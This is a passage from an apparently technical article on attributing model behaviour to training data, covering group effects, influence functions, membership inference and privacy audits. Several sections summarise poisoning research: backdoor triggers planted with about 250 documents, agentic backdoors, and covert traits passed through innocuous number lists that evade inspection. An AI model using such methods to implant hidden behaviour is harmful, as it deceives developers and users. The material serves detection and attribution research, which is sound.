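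Zhang and colleagues include the learning rate and other optimizer settings in the treatment along with the stage's data, so a large effect does not show that the documents in that stage were responsible. Stages can also be redundant. If two rounds of fine-tuning teach the same behaviour, skipping either one may change very little. Redundancy among individual steps is a problem for the estimator too. It adds up the effects of steps, so it cannot represent a behaviour that any half of them would have been enough to teach.

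### Count against percentage in data poisoning

Researchers have often described poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data an attacker controls. Developers train larger models on more data, so if an attack required a fixed percentage, the attacker would need many more documents for a larger model. If success depends instead on the number of documents, the attack gets no harder as models grow.

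Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared the two mappings. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the pretraining data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The documents trained the model to produce meaningless text whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

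They measured the behaviour by how much the phrase increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with increases above 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The outcome was similar even though the share fell more than twentyfold, so the number of documents was a much better summary than their share of the tokens.

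This comparison changes the size of the model along with the amount of data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data are a cleaner test because they vary the share of planted text fourfold in a model of fixed size, and they also gave similar results. Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different planted behaviour, a switch from English to German. They varied the share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had seen.

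In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. The curves the researchers fitted to these results imply that the number of planted examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. Between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, log log n rises by only about a quarter.

The threshold of 250 applies to one behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more complex one, using two versions of the planted text at the same share of the training data. The largest model showed the behaviour on 93% of test prompts with one version and 11% with the other.

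### Individual and group effects past the threshold

Souly and colleagues found that models with 250 documents and models with 500 both learned the behaviour. This implies that removing one document from 500 would have little effect on whether a model learns it, although they did not test removing documents one at a time.

To simplify, suppose that the behaviour appears at a rate of 0.8 if the training set has at least 200 planted documents and never appears otherwise.

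| Planted documents | Leave-one-out effect of each | Sum of these effects | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Past the threshold, the documents are redundant, and their leave-one-out effects are zero, the same as those of 100 documents with no influence. At exactly 200 documents, they are complementary, and their individual effects sum to 200 times the group effect. In a real model, the effect would rise more gradually with the number of documents, but individual effects would still be close to zero well above the threshold. An average marginal effect would be large only at inclusion rates that keep the number of documents near the threshold.

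A filter that catches half of 500 planted documents leaves 250, which were enough for every model size that Souly and colleagues tested.

### What the count leaves out

Even in these experiments, the number of planted documents did not fully summarize exposure. When Souly and colleagues continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they made planted documents 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any. The model needed more planted documents when these batches contained a higher share of them. The researchers hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on such documents, and a batch provides one step however many it contains. If so, the number of these steps would measure exposure better than the number of documents. They expect the difference to be small in realistic attacks, where few planted documents would fall into the same batch.

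Later training on clean data also affects the model's behaviour. When Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 more steps without planted documents, the planted behaviour slowly weakened. The rate of decline differed between mixtures that had all reached a success rate near 100%. In fine-tuning, a behaviour learned at the start had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Two models trained on the same number of planted documents can therefore behave very differently, and a claim about a partly trained model may not hold for the finished one.

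In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a larger failure, a behaviour that neither the count nor the share predicts. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

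The longer training does not explain this, since the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. The share of Michael lists predicts the rate no better than their count does. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% with no Michael lists, 59% when they made up 30% of the data, and 0% when they made up all of it. The total amount of other data does not explain the result either, because the rate was 0% when general instruction data replaced the clean lists.

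Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every example has both the name and the number task, nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with German. Examples with the task but without the name resolve the ambiguity. In their simple regression model, the share of the trait that the fine-tuned model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p is the number of Michael lists, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a close match. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task or to the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, L is 0.03 for the 5,000 lists alone and 0.76 after the addition of 100,000 closely matched examples. With unrelated data it stays at 0.03.

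When there are many matched clean examples, the last term nearly vanishes and L depends only on n_p. This could explain why a count worked so well for Souly and colleagues. Almost all pretraining text lacks the trigger phrase, and in their fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests they added one refusal without the phrase for every planted example. But the regression model is only a hypothesis, and it does not explain why one of the models Clarke and colleagues tested learned German from 50,000 Michael lists with no clean data.

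An adequate exposure here needs at least two components, the number of Michael lists and the number of matched clean ones. *Unbiased estimation for additive exposure models* (Kung and Sussman, 2022) treats the additivity of such components as a separate assumption from the correctness of the mapping. Additivity fails here because either kind of list alone produces no German. Removing all the clean lists would lower the rate from 72% to 0%, so harmless-looking data has as large a group effect as the data that carries the trait. An investigator who tested only the suspicious examples would conclude they were safe.

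### Testing a mapping

No statistical test can detect every way an exposure mapping might be wrong. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves this for experiments that observe each unit once. If a treatment does nothing and each unit's outcome is +1 or −1 at random, the data look like a series of coin tosses. They look the same if the treatment instead reverses every unit's outcome, although it then has the largest effect possible. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which departures from a mapping they want to detect and design a test for those.

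Several existing tests compare a mapping with a more detailed one. *Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure* (2023) uses rerandomization. If a count is sufficient, then the number of documents from a particular source should make no difference among training sets with the same count. A researcher can calculate the observed difference in scores, reassign the treatments many times under the experiment's rules, and check how often a difference that large arises by chance. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) notes that the choice of test statistic affects which failures such a test can detect. Huber, Kueck and Mattes (2026), in *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder*, train a neural network to find a richer summary of the treatments, then test whether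 that summary still helps predict outcomes once the simple exposure is known.

Someone who can retrain a model has a more direct option, because the same behaviour score can be measured on two training sets of their choosing:

1. Choose a mapping and list what it leaves out.
2. Name two training sets that have the same exposure but differ in the omitted feature most likely to matter.
3. Train several models on each set with the same procedure.
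4. Compare the average scores against a difference, fixed in advance, that would change the claim.

An investigator who uses the count of bad answers as the exposure might test that choice by training some models on all 200 bad answers and the other 9,800 examples, and others on the same 200 with only 800 other examples, for the same number of steps. If the rate of hostile replies again varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, twelve models per training set are enough to detect a gap of ten points but not a gap of one. If the rates differ, the investigator can add the amount of other data to the exposure and test the new mapping in the same way.

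If two training sets get the same score, that supports the mapping only for the feature that varied between them, and only if the score could have changed. Two training sets with 5,000 planted documents each might produce the same behaviour even if dilution doubled the number needed, because both would be far above the threshold. The comparison is more informative near the point where the behaviour appears, which was between 100 and 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

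## Deciding what the available evidence can settle

An investigator who can retrain a model at will can compare any two training sets. Most people who judge attribution claims have less evidence, such as results from removing documents one at a time, or a finished model and a partial list of its training data. They should check whether such evidence could settle the claim before they estimate anything from it.

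An estimand is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Lesci and colleagues treat identification as a separate step, after choosing an estimand and before choosing a method to estimate it. Identification is also separate from precision and the amount of compute required. A leave-one-out effect of one percentage point may take hundreds of training runs to measure, but enough runs will bring the estimate as close to the truth as anyone needs. If an estimand is not identified, more runs of the same kind cannot do this, because several values would fit the data even without noise.

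To prove that an estimand is not identified, it is enough to describe two situations that produce the same data but give the estimand different values.

### Single removals do not identify a group effect

The lock example provides such a proof. Suppose an investigator trains models on the full set, on the set without document a, and on the set without document b, and averages over enough runs to remove all noise.

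| Training set | Score if a and b are redundant | Score if a and b are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Without a | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Without b | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Without either (not tested) | 0 | 0.8 |

The group effect is 0.8 if the documents are redundant and 0 if they are irrelevant. A method that uses only the three tested scores must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. Three scores cannot determine all four unknown numbers in the general form of the score, v = k + αx + βy + γxy. Assuming that γ is 0 would identify the group effect, but only by ruling out redundancy in advance.

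The same argument works for m copies of the instructions. Suppose the score in one situation is 0.8 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise, while the score in the other is always 0.8. The two situations agree on 2^m − 1 of the 2^m possible training sets and differ only when every copy is missing. With 24 copies, an investigator could test 16,777,215 training sets without learning whether the group effect is 0.8 or 0.

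Without assumptions that link the scores of different training sets, the only way to learn a group's effect is to train models with the whole group removed. If we have only a score of 0.8 from the full training set, the group's effect could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, because the score is a rate between 0 and 1.

Including each of the 24 copies at random with probability one half identifies the group effect, because every combination of the copies could then occur. But a training set with none of them would be so rare that an investigator who already suspects these 24 documents should remove them all deliberately.

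### Documents that always appear together

Random inclusion identifies the group effect because it satisfies overlap, the condition that every exposure being compared had a positive chance of occurring. Overlap fails if, for example, a supplier sells documents a and b only as a bundle, so that every training set has both or neither. If the score is 0.8 with the bundle and 0 without it, the scores fit both the redundant pair and the complementary pair. Since x always equals y, the formula reduces to v = k + (α + β + γ)x, and the data identify only the sum α + β + γ, which is the effect of the bundle, and not the effect of either document alone.

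A design that never includes both documents has a similar problem. Experimenters often pair similar units and treat exactly one unit in each pair, which can make comparisons more precise. But Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017) point out in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* that if paired units affect each other, the data cannot separate the effect of a unit's own treatment from the effect of its partner's. In the lock example, a training set with exactly one of two identical copies always scores 0.8, the same score as when both documents are soup recipes.

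### Bounds from the direction of the interactions

Someone who cannot train a model without the group may still be able to narrow down its effect by assuming that the interactions all go in one direction. Suppose the units are redundant throughout, so that adding a unit never has a larger effect on a larger training set than on a smaller one inside it. Mathematicians call such a score submodular:

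v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {a}) − v(T) whenever S is part of T and a is not in T.

Let R be the training set without the group G, and add the members of G back to R one at a time. The changes in the score sum to the group effect, v(N) − v(R). Each change is at least as large as that member's leave-one-out effect, because the leave-one-out effect measures what the member adds when everything else is already present. Each change is also no larger than the effect of adding that member alone to R. Summing over the members a of G gives

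Σ [v(N) − v(N∖{a})] ≤ v(N) − v(R) ≤ Σ [v(R ∪ {a}) − v(R)].

If the units are complementary throughout, both inequalities reverse.

| Pair | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Group effect | Sum of effects of adding each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Complementary | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two bounds are useful at different times. Leave-one-out effects help someone who has the full training set but has not trained without the group. Measuring the effect of adding each unit alone requires v(R), and anyone who also knows v(N) can get the group's effect by subtracting, so these measurements are more useful before a developer trains on the whole group. Suppose each of 20 new data sources, added alone to the existing data, raises the rate of hostile answers by half a percentage point. Adding all 20 raises the rate by at most ten points if the sources are redundant throughout,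 and by at least ten if they are complementary.

The bounds can be very loose. Removing larger blocks gives a lower bound at least as good as removing single examples, but in the bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues, removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed a misalignment rate of about 45%. Adding up the effects of removing each of five such blocks would give a lower bound near zero, even though the whole group is responsible for almost all of that rate.

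The bounds can also be wrong, because units can be complementary below a threshold and redundant above it. In the earlier example with 500 planted documents and a threshold of 200, every leave-one-out effect is 0, and so is the effect of adding any one document to clean data. Assuming that the documents are always redundant, or always complementary, would then give an upper bound of 0 on the group effect, which is actually 0.8.

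### Three levels of access

Claims about memorisation are easier to settle in some ways, because each document has its own outcome. Even and colleagues measure memorisation by how much including a text in the training data changes its membership inference score on average, and they consider three levels of access to the model.

| Access | What the evaluator does | Equivalent in medicine |
|---|---|---|
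| Many runs | Trains a new model for each test text, including the text or not by a coin toss | A randomised trial |
| One run | Tosses a coin for each of many texts and trains a single model | A randomised trial with interference |
| A finished model | Compares texts known to be in the training set with texts known to be absent | An observational study with interference and confounding |

With many runs, the evaluator subtracts the average score of the excluded texts from the average score of the included texts. The error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of texts, but testing 1,000 texts takes 1,000 models.

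With one run, the evaluator does the same subtraction. Even and colleagues prove that the average effect is still identified, since the coin tosses make inclusion independent of everything else about a text. But all the scores come from one model and may share errors that do not average out, so using more texts does not guarantee a better estimate.

### When one run is enough

The size of these shared errors depends on how much a single text can change the model. Even and colleagues prove a bound for attacks that use the model's loss on a text as the score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − Ce^(−t), where C is a constant and t sets the level of confidence,

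|estimate − true effect| = O(√(t/n) + α√(nt) + β√(nt)).

Here α and β have new meanings. α is the most that replacing one training text can change the model's average loss on new texts, and β is the most that it can change the loss on any other training text. The term √(t/n) is ordinary sampling error. The other two terms come from interference and grow with the number of test texts. For the estimate to approach the truth, α and β must shrink faster than 1/√n.

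If we ignore t and the constants, the sampling error for 1,000 test texts is about 0.03. When α is one in a million, its term is about 0.00003, which makes no practical difference. When α is one in a thousand, its term is as large as the sampling error.

For some simpler models, including regularised linear regression, α is about 1/N, where N is the number of training texts. Similar results hold for neural networks under stricter conditions, such as early stopping. A model that fits its training data perfectly has β = 0, and one that nearly does has a small β. Language models that see each text only once do not usually fit it that closely, so showing that their β is small requires a separate argument.

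Earlier work limited the number of units that affect one another instead of the size of the effects. Sävje and colleagues show that standard estimates approach the average effect if the fraction of units that share influences with a typical unit approaches zero as the sample grows. If each of 10,000 units shares influences with 100 others, the estimate may be only about as precise as one from 100 independent units, and the usual confidence intervals may be too narrow. A training run violates the limit on shared influences because every text affects the scores of all the others at least slightly. The stability conditions allow this as long as each effect is tiny. Neither approach covers a run in which one text greatly changes the scores of most others.

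### Confounding in finished models

Outsiders usually have only the finished model, often without its training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that attribution, as they define it, largely fails without that data. The remaining option is membership inference.

To test an attack on a finished model, evaluators often compare Wikipedia pages from before the model's training cutoff with pages from after it. Newer pages may mention names absent from its training data, so the model would predict those pages worse even if it had not been trained on the older pages. The comparison is therefore confounded, because a page's date influences both whether it was included in training and how it scores.

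Even and colleagues correct for it with the propensity score π(x), the probability that a text with features x is in the training set. In practice, they train a classifier to tell the included texts from the excluded ones and use its predicted probabilities. The estimate is

(1/n₁) [Σ Yᵢ over included texts − Σ Yᵢ π(xᵢ)/(1 − π(xᵢ)) over excluded texts],

where Yᵢ is the attack score of text i and n₁ is the number of included texts. An excluded text counts for more if it resembles the included ones.

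Suppose a model's training data includes 90 news articles and 10 computer programs, and excludes 10 news articles and 90 programs. News articles score 0.6 and programs 0.2 when the model hasn't trained on them, and including a text adds 0.1 to its score. The average is then 0.66 for included texts and 0.24 for excluded ones, a difference of 0.42. The propensity score, the probability that a text of a given type is included, is 0.9 for news and 0.1 for programs. Weighting each excluded text by its odds of inclusion, 9 for news and 1/9 for programs, makes the 10 news articles count as 90 and the 90 programs as 10. The weighted average for excluded texts is 0.56, so the difference becomes 0.10, the true effect.

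The researchers tested the correction on models that also had a fair comparison group. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random included example scores higher than a random excluded one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and data | AUC before correction | AUC after correction | AUC with a fair comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
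| Fine-tuned Pythia-70m, press statement titles | Above 0.95 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

In the test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the confounding was deliberate. Nine-tenths of the included images were clean and one-tenth had added noise, while the excluded images had the reverse mix. The language model, Pythia-70m, was trained on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, and the excluded titles came from the second Trump administration. Before correction, the attack mostly detected the difference in language between the two administrations' titles. For a much larger Pythia model, the correction removed most of the apparent memorisation of scientific papers, code and medical articles.

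The method assumes that the features capture everything that influences both inclusion and the score. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of included text had some chance of exclusion. If the propensity score π(x) can be as high as 1 − η, the sampling error in the bound grows by a factor of 1/η. With η = 0.01, a single excluded text can count as 99 texts. Errors in the estimated propensity scores add a further term.

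If every text published before a cutoff is in the training set and every later one is absent, the date alone determines membership, which violates overlap. For this reason, Even and colleagues base the propensity score on a text's words or on a numerical representation of the text. This works only if the date doesn't affect the attack score beyond what those features capture.

### Training order as a natural experiment

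In 2024, Lesci and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the order in which a model trains on its data. The developers of the Pythia models had published the training order and saved a copy of each model (a checkpoint) every 1,000 steps. Because the order was random, the timing of each text in training provided a natural experiment.

The method is called difference-in-differences. To estimate memorisation at checkpoint c of texts from training step g, it compares their improvement since just before step g with that of texts the model never trained on:

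[Y_c(g) − Y_(g−1)(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_(g−1)(∞)].

Here Y is the average log-probability that the model at a given checkpoint assigns to a set of texts, and ∞ marks the untrained texts. If the trained texts improve from −100 to −90 while the untrained texts improve from −102 to −97, the estimated effect is 10 − 5 = 5. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets would have improved equally without training on either. The trained texts can therefore be easier from the start, as −100 against −102 suggests, without biasing the result. The method also assumes training has no effect before it happens.

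Repeating this for many training steps and checkpoints gives a memorisation profile. In the Pythia models, memorisation right after training on a text rose and fell with the learning rate. Much of it had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, when memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. The profile of a model with 410 million parameters predicted that of one with 12 billion well.

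These results are averages over texts from the same part of training. Lesci and colleagues state that the design does not support causal claims about individual texts.

### Interference in one-run privacy audits

Privacy auditors also try to work with a single training run. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A common variant allows a small probability of failure. Auditors look for evidence that the true ε is larger than claimed.

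*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (Boglioni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the one-run procedure that Thomas Steinke and colleagues introduced in 2023. The auditor prepares test records called canaries and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and can abstain on the rest. If ε is 2, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right, so a higher success rate over enough guesses is evidence of a larger ε.

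The lower bound from such an audit is valid but can be far below the true ε. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that three things cause the gap. The algorithm may expose only a few records, it may expose records only in rare outputs, or its output may mix the records together. They identify this mixing, a form of interference, as the key barrier to closing the gap.

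One example is an algorithm that takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. It offers no privacy against someone who knows every entry but one, because that person can work out the last entry with certainty. But an auditor who has drawn all the entries at random can do no better than guess. In attribution terms, removing a one always changes the result, but at an inclusion rate of one half, the average marginal effect of a one is zero because adding it makes an even total odd as often as it makes an odd total even.

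Keinan and colleagues also simulated audits of DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy. The true ε was 2. The audit's average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary for each of 1,000 model coordinates, and 0.62 with eight per coordinate. The bound rose because more canaries allow more confident guesses, but beyond a certain number the added interference outweighed this benefit. Keinan and colleagues propose revealing the answer to each guess before the auditor makes the next one. In a simplified one-step simulation, this version kept improving as they added canaries, while the ordinary audit got worse beyond five per coordinate.

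Another solution is to choose canaries that interfere less. IBIS, a method from *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), uses influence functions to select images that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on each other's. It then adjusts the pixels to make the canaries easier to detect, while penalizing pairs of canaries whose internal representations in the model overlap.

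Dagréou and colleagues measured interference by checking how much the effect of including a canary on its own score varied with which other canaries were present. The penalty reduced this variation about tenfold on CIFAR-10. It also raised the share of included canaries that the attack detected from 11% to 31%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of excluded canaries. At the same threshold, the attack detected 5% of random images, 22% of images with wrong labels and 15% of the canaries of Boglioni and colleagues. However, when Dagréou and colleagues audited models with differential privacy, their canaries and those of Boglioni and colleagues did about equally well. One-run audits also remain weaker than audits with many runs.

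Canaries like these help an auditor look for the worst leaks. They do not show how well the model remembers ordinary documents, because the designers chose them to be unusually detectable and to have little in common with one another.

### Why recall results do not settle claims about broad behaviour

One-run methods work because each text has its own outcome. A run with 1,000 randomly included texts provides 1,000 recall scores but only one rate of hostile answers. Even if the texts' effects on hostility added up, an investigator would have one equation for 1,001 unknowns, the baseline rate and each text's effect. Asking the chatbot more questions would measure the rate more precisely but would not add an equation.

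Comparing included and excluded texts within the run does not help either, because the same model produces both sets of scores. Sävje and colleagues give an extreme example in which every unit's outcome equals the total number of treated units. Treating one more unit raises its outcome by 1, but if the experimenter always treats the same number, all units have the same outcome and comparing treated with untreated units gives 0. A document's effect on a broad behaviour is similar because it is an effect on the model as a whole. Difference-in-differences is designed to remove such shared effects. If a batch of texts makes the model better at predicting all English text, its predictions of the untrained texts improve too, and the method subtracts that improvement.

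Documents can shape a model's behaviour without leaving any sign of memorisation. Even and colleagues prove that if test texts greatly outnumber the model's parameters and training is stable enough, the average effect of a text on its own score is close to zero. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to a million points, removing any one point hardly moves the line, although the points together determine it. A model could likewise become hostile because of texts that no membership inference attack can detect.

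The average effect also doesn't determine the effect of each text. An average of 0.1 could mean that every text has an effect of 0.1, or that one text in ten has an effect of 1 and the rest have none. As in a medical trial, nobody observes both outcomes for the same text. We also can't infer from the average what would happen if all the texts were missing. Sävje and colleagues cite a proof that, under conditions like theirs, no estimator reliably approaches the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, however large the sample.

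Researchers can still test several claims about behaviour in one training run if each claim concerns a different behaviour. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens. For example, one experiment planted a hidden trigger and another added synthetic mathematics problems. They measured a separate outcome for each experiment and compared it with the same outcome in a model trained without any of the experiments. The comparison gives each experiment's effect if the experiments are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has the same distribution whichever others are present.

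To check for independence, they continued training an existing checkpoint for a few steps with data from one experiment at a time, then with data from all ten, and measured every outcome each time. They found no significant effects of one experiment on another's outcome, though they note that the check does not suit one of the ten. The same check found connections between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

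The check covers 11 of the 1,023 possible combinations of ten experiments, and results from a few training steps after a checkpoint may not hold over a full training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn that experiments on similar behaviours may affect each other. An investigator with two suspected causes of hostility cannot use this design to separate their effects, because both act on the same score. Separating them requires some models trained without the first suspected source, some without the second, and some without both.

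## Estimating group effects from gradients

Retraining a model without each suspected source gives the most direct evidence, but few investigators can retrain a large model more than a handful of times. Gradient-based methods need only one trained model and its training data, and they use little enough compute to score every example in a large dataset. However, most of them estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, which ignores interactions between the examples.

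### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. Heo and colleagues derive them in detail.

Suppose a model is trained on n examples, and its parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ), where ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ. Let f(θ) be the quantity to explain. The method requires the gradient of f, which is hard to compute when f is the share of answers that a grader calls hostile, so investigators usually use the loss on a particular answer instead.

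The derivation starts by giving every example in a group G a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε Σ_{i∈G} ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is the original training loss, and setting ε = −1/n removes the group by giving it zero weight.

Next comes the shift in the parameters. At a minimum the gradient of the training loss is zero, and this remains true as ε changes and the minimum moves. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives the slope at ε = 0:

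dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ Σ_{i∈G} gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If we write uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ and extrapolate linearly from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n, the parameters shift by about (1/n) Σ uᵢ.

Finally, we treat f as a straight line too, which gives the estimated change in f after the removal:

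f(θ̂ without G) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ Σ_{i∈G} uᵢ.

If f is the behaviour score, this is an estimate of the group effect with its sign reversed.

The result is a sum with one term per example, so it is additive whatever the model is like. The additivity comes from the two straight-line approximations. On the exact path, the slope at any other value of ε is

−(H + ε Σ_{i∈G} Hᵢ)⁻¹ Σ_{i∈G} gᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i, and all the derivatives are taken at the parameters for that ε. As the group loses weight, its contribution to the curvature shrinks and its members' gradients change. Both changes depend on which other examples are losing weight at the same time. The influence function ignores them and uses the values at ε = 0 for the whole path.

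### The average of ten numbers

The error is easy to calculate for a model with a single parameter, the average of n numbers. The average minimises the squared loss ½(x − θ)², so H is 1 and the gradient for a number m is the mean minus m. Removing k copies of m shifts the average by

k(mean − m)/(n − k),

while the summed influences give

k(mean − m)/n.

Suppose five of ten numbers are 0 and the other five are 10, so the average is 5. The table shows what happens as we remove zeros.

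| Zeros removed | True rise in the average | Sum of influences | Sum of true leave-one-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.78 |

Removing all five zeros raises the average by 5, to 10, but the summed influences predict only half of that shift. More accurate scores for the individual numbers would hardly help. Even the exact leave-one-out changes add up to only 2.78, so 2.22 of the 2.50 error comes from adding the changes together. The first removal raises the average by 0.56 and the fifth by 1.67, because each zero has a larger effect when fewer others remain.

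Summing influences overestimates the effect of adding copies, because each new copy matters less than the one before. Five more zeros would lower the average from 5 to 3.33, a shift of 1.67, but the summed influences again predict 2.50. Summed scores for duplicates therefore underestimate the effect of removing the group and overestimate the effect of adding it. The redundant lock documents showed the same pattern.

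### Tests on groups in simple models

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues compared summed influences with retraining on five datasets, including spam emails and hospital records. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets the assumptions of the derivation. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They chose similar examples for many of the groups to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible.

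The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99. But the predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a large factor, though they did not consistently underestimate the change for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. An investigator could use such predictions to decide which of several sources to study first, but not to support a claim that removing a source lowers the rate of hostile replies from 30% to 5%.

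Koh and colleagues also showed that the high correlations depend on the data. For k copies of one example, a more accurate approximation called a Newton step, which recalculates the curvature without the group, gives

influence estimate / (1 − kh),

where h is the share of the curvature in that example's direction that a single copy provides. For the ten numbers h is 0.1, and the formula gives the exact answer. Now suppose that two groups of five copies have the same summed influence. If h is 0.02 in one group and 0.19 in the other, their effects are 1.1 and 20 times the estimate. The correction is largest when few other examples resemble the group, so a ranking by summed influence can miss exactly the documents that have no substitute elsewhere in the data. In one artificial dataset, the researchers even found groups where the influence and the Newton step had opposite signs.

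A Newton step could replace the influence function, and it was very accurate on most of these datasets. But it requires inverting a new matrix for every group, which takes a lot of computation for a model with many parameters.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed a correction that needs less computation. They increase the weight of the remaining examples as the group loses weight, to keep the total constant. For a group that makes up a share s of the data, this multiplies the first-order estimate by 1/(1 − s), which is enough to make it exact for the ten numbers. A second-order term then adjusts for groups whose curvature differs from that of the full dataset.

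In logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correction raised the estimates' correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55% when half of the examples were removed. It helped less with small random groups, which barely move the parameters, and more with small groups from a single class. The correction failed on a neural network with two hidden layers, where both the original and corrected estimates were too small and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

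### Searching for the most influential group

Investigators often want to find the group of training examples with the largest effect. The usual shortcut is to score each example individually and take those with the highest scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu et al., 2024) proves that this can fail even in linear regression.

One is that the influence function underestimates the effect of a single example by a factor of 1 − h, where h is now the example's leverage, a measure of how unusual its inputs are. An outlier can therefore have the largest true effect without having the highest score. Correcting each score for leverage solves this problem but leaves the interactions. Removing c identical examples has

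c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one of them. With five copies and a leverage of 0.1, as in the ten numbers, the ratio is 9 instead of 5. A cluster of moderately ranked examples can therefore matter more than a pair from the top of the list. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, where the two examples with the largest individual effects have a smaller effect together than one of them has alone.

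Their partial solution is an adaptive search, which removes the top example, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats. It did better than one-time scoring in their experiments, including some with neural networks, but it requires new calculations at every step. It also works only if removing a single example has some effect. With ten identical copies of the lock instructions, removing any one copy has no effect, so the search has no basis for picking any of them.

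Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether dropping a small part of the data, such as fewer than 1% of a study's participants, could reverse a conclusion. They can't check every possible subset, so they use approximations based on influence. These approximations can miss a small group that would overturn the conclusion. Earlier work found such failures in data built by an adversary or after dropping more than 1% of the examples. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt et al., 2024) presents failures in natural data, where dropping a surprisingly small fraction was enough to change the conclusion. A search that finds no influential group is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

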